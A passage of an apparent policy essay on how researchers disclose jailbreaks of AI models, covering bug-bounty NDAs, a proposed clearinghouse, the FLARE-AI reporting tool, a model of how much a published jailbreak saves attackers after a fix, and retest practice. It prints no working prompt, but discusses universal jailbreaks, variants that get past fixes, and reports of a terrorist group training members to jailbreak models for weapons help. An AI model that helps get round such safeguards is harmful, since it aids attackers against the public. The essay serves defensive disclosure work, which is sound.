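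The same group proposed a Disclosure Coordination Center, which would pass each report to everyone affected, set the period before publication and handle requests to extend it. Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026) describe the first step towards this, the FLARE-AI reporting tool, in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One*. They estimate that filling in the forms to report one flaw to a dozen organisations could take a day or more. FLARE-AI requires only six answers, with up to 30 optional ones, and produces a single report for all the organisations. But in July 2026 it was still a demonstration, and only a few organisations had agreed to receive reports from it directly. For the rest, it produced a list of recipients and a file that the researcher had to send.

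British officials have been more cautious. In a joint post in September 2025, the AI Security Institute and the National Cyber Security Centre broadly welcomed bounties for ways around AI safeguards, but warned that sorting and handling the reports could take a lot of work, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats*. They advised developers to define a programme's scope clearly and deal with known weaknesses before inviting outsiders. According to Rowe, in *Disclosure advice for AI system developers*, they also said that companies need mature security processes first, or they might mishandle the reports. The agencies left open how public such programmes should be and how to handle attacks that work on several models.

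Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose that NDAs cover harmful answers and full prompts, but let researchers describe their work in general terms once the jailbreak is fixed or an agreed period has passed. The NDAs would also let researchers tell governments and other affected companies about the jailbreak. In the longer term, they propose an independent clearinghouse that would check who is submitting reports, grade the reports against a shared standard, and notify all affected companies and relevant government bodies at the same time. It would then publish the number of jailbreaks found in each model, their severity and how long they took to fix.

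Both authors find jailbreaks themselves, and Gleave's organisation tests models for developers and governments, so they would benefit from some of these changes. But their proposals are fairly modest. A company with an NDA could narrow it without waiting for a clearinghouse, and the members of the Frontier Model Forum have already agreed to share information. The statistics on time-to-fix would be especially useful, because outsiders have very little evidence about how quickly companies respond.

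### Openness and secrecy

The best evidence for publishing jailbreaks comes from software, where Arora, Krishnan and colleagues found that publication makes companies patch vulnerabilities. Publication also lets outsiders check what a company says about its own fixes. If researchers can't publish, some won't report at all. Barton-Cooper and Gleave quote one person who was interested in OpenAI's biology bounty but thought signing an NDA was "a lot to ask". They also say that many jailbreakers post their findings on X.

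But most of these benefits don't require anyone to publish a working prompt. A report that a company left a universal jailbreak open for 60 days embarrasses the company even without the prompt, and outsiders can judge a fix from an independent tester's results. It is uncertain whether reports without the prompt would create as much pressure, because Arora, Krishnan and colleagues studied disclosures that included the details. Project Zero's trial of announcing reports without technical details may eventually help answer this.

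Secrecy is easier to justify for jailbreaks than for software flaws. Users can sometimes protect themselves from a published software flaw before there is a patch, for example by switching off the affected feature. The potential victims of a weapons jailbreak can't do anything similar, because they don't control the model. Copying a published prompt also takes little skill, and Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite reports that the terrorist group Boko Haram trains its members in jailbreaking to get help with weapons and planning attacks. Secrecy is also more effective than it is for software, because a fix to a hosted model reveals little about the weakness it addresses.

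All of this justifies keeping a prompt secret while it is useful to attackers, but not keeping secret whether the company fixed the problem. OpenAI's April terms covered communications as well as prompts, so a participant who found that a fix failed against a simple variant couldn't tell anyone outside the programme. If the NDA also prevents a researcher from warning other companies, their users and the public can be left exposed. Anthropic has promised to notify the US government of significant jailbreaks and share the new safeguards for testing, which reduces the problem, but only for jailbreaks Anthropic itself considers significant.

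### What a published jailbreak is worth after the fix

In software, it is usually safe to publish the details of a flaw once everyone has installed a complete patch. With jailbreaks, the details may still help attackers to find a variant that gets past the fix. Suppose that it takes s hours to find a jailbreak for the fixed model from scratch, and v hours when starting from the published one. Publication then saves each attacker

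max(0, s − v)

The saving is never negative because attackers can ignore a publication that doesn't help them. The table gives four invented examples.

| Effect of the fix | From scratch (s) | From the published jailbreak (v) | Saved by publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stops the whole class | 100 hours | 100 hours | 0 hours |
| Blocks the technique, but a close variant works | 40 hours | 2 hours | 38 hours |
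| Blocks the technique, but an unrelated one works | 40 hours | 40 hours | 0 hours |
| Makes this and similar techniques harder to use | 100 hours | 60 hours | 40 hours |

How well a fix works doesn't alone determine whether publication is safe. In the third example, the fix achieved little because attackers could switch to something else, but that also means the old technique is no longer useful to them. In the fourth, the fix made attacks much harder, but publication would undo much of that improvement.

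A developer could estimate both numbers by giving the fixed model to two teams of similar skill, only one of which has seen the original jailbreak. This would be expensive, and one pair of teams wouldn't settle much because people vary so much, but it could still be worthwhile for a serious universal jailbreak. OpenAI's account of the repeated tests of GPT-5.6 Sol gives neither number, although the returning testers knew the system's earlier weaknesses.

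The saving also can't be larger than s, so it is small when a model is already easy to jailbreak. By FAR.AI's estimates, publishing one more universal jailbreak would save an attacker who has its software at most about $58 for Grok 4.5, but perhaps more than $14,000 for Claude Fable 5. People without the software or the skill to search may have no chance of finding a jailbreak themselves, so a prompt they can copy is worth far more to them on any model where it still works.

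### Four choices

What a researcher should do depends on which kind of fix the company has made.

| Choice | The fix stops the class | The fix only displaces attackers | The fix mainly raises the cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| How long to wait before publishing | Until every affected company has the fix | Longer for the prompt if close variants still work, but not if attackers have moved to something unrelated | Until a retest has measured the new cost |
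| How much to publish | The method, without the harmful answers | A general description and the retest results | A general description and how much work a new attack takes |
| Whom to notify | Every affected company | Every affected company on the same day | Every affected company, and government testers for serious risks |
| Whether to demand retests on variants | Yes, to confirm that it is true | Yes, after every new fix | Yes, with attackers who adapt and whose time is recorded |

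The evidence for well-defended hosted models fits the last column best, since in adaptive tests the fixes mostly made attacks take more effort. Weakly defended models fit the middle column better. So far, few jailbreak fixes have been shown to fit the first column, which describes what a software developer hopes for from a good patch.

The usual 90-day disclosure deadline seems too long for the first fix to a hosted model. Anthropic trained and deployed a new classifier for Fable 5 in less than three weeks, although it was under unusual pressure, with the model offline. A company with the right staff could probably meet a deadline of about 30 days for blocking the reported technique. Finding the shared cause takes longer, so it needs a later deadline. At each deadline, the researcher could publish what the company had done, but keep the prompt private if it or a close variant still worked.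 This would give the company a reason to hurry without giving attackers the prompt just because a fix was late.

There may be no good date for releasing a jailbreak prompt, because even after a company retires the model it targeted, the technique may work on that model's successor. OpenAI replays old jailbreaks on new models for this reason. Researchers should test an old prompt on current models, including those from other companies, before publishing it.

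Publishing even a general description of a jailbreak carries some risk, since FAR.AI's combinations show how much attackers can do with published ideas. But defenders learn from the same ideas, and someone who reads only a description still has to work out part of the attack. Policymakers most need to know the success rate, the number of tries, the hours spent and the company's response time. These details reveal much less about how to carry out an attack, and in most cases a researcher could publish them soon after the fix.

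The developer should get everything, including the full prompt, the failed attempts and the harmful answers. Peng and colleagues needed a real example to imitate when training their classifier, and Zhang and colleagues' results suggest that training against the answers may generalize better than training against the prompt. If the answers concern weapons, the researcher should send them only through a secure channel, and ordinary email usually isn't secure.

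**Whom to notify.** Attackers can use whichever model is slowest to get a fix. This is the main reason to support FLARE-AI or a clearinghouse, and to object to NDAs that leave it unclear whether a jailbreak may be reported to other companies. But every added recipient could leak the jailbreak. If each has an independent 2% chance of leaking it (an invented figure), the chance of at least one leak among twelve recipients is about 22%. A coordinator could limit this risk by first testing the jailbreak on each company's model, then sending the full prompt only to companies whose models are vulnerable and a general warning to the rest.

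Reporting a jailbreak to government testers is useful when they can investigate it. The AI Security Institute says that Anthropic and OpenAI gave it non-public tools and details of their safeguards, so it can look for the cause of a jailbreak in ways most outside researchers can't. But the suspension of Fable 5 may make companies and researchers hesitate to involve the government. A shared severity scale would help if both officials and companies agreed to use it.

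**Whether to demand retests.** A researcher should always ask for a retest on variants, because without one nobody can tell which column of the table applies. Anthropic's figure of over 99% for the Amazon technique, for example, is compatible with all three columns. The test should use variants that the developer hasn't seen and allow at least one skilled person to adapt the attack. It should also measure how many harmless requests the system blocks, and replay older jailbreaks, since Tehabsim and colleagues found that a fix for one family of attacks can weaken a detector against others. 0DIN says it tests every new model against all the jailbreaks in its catalogue, which is a good way to find old weaknesses that have returned, but not new variants.

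If testers try 100 randomly chosen variants of a patched jailbreak and none works, up to about 3% of such variants could still work, at 95% confidence. A 3% success rate is enough for an attacker who can automate thousands of tries.

The original researcher is often the best person to run the test, as Stone argues for software, but current bounties give researchers little reason to do it. OpenAI's April programme offered its full reward only for the first universal jailbreak. Anthropic's general security programme, which doesn't cover jailbreaks, pays a single bounty for several flaws with the same underlying cause. If a jailbreak programme used that rule, a researcher who found ten variants would earn no more than one who stopped after the first. A company could instead hold back part of the reward until after the fix, then pay it for an honest attempt to get past the new safeguards, even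 if the attempt fails. It would also need to keep a private copy of the old system so that the researcher could measure how much harder the attack had become.
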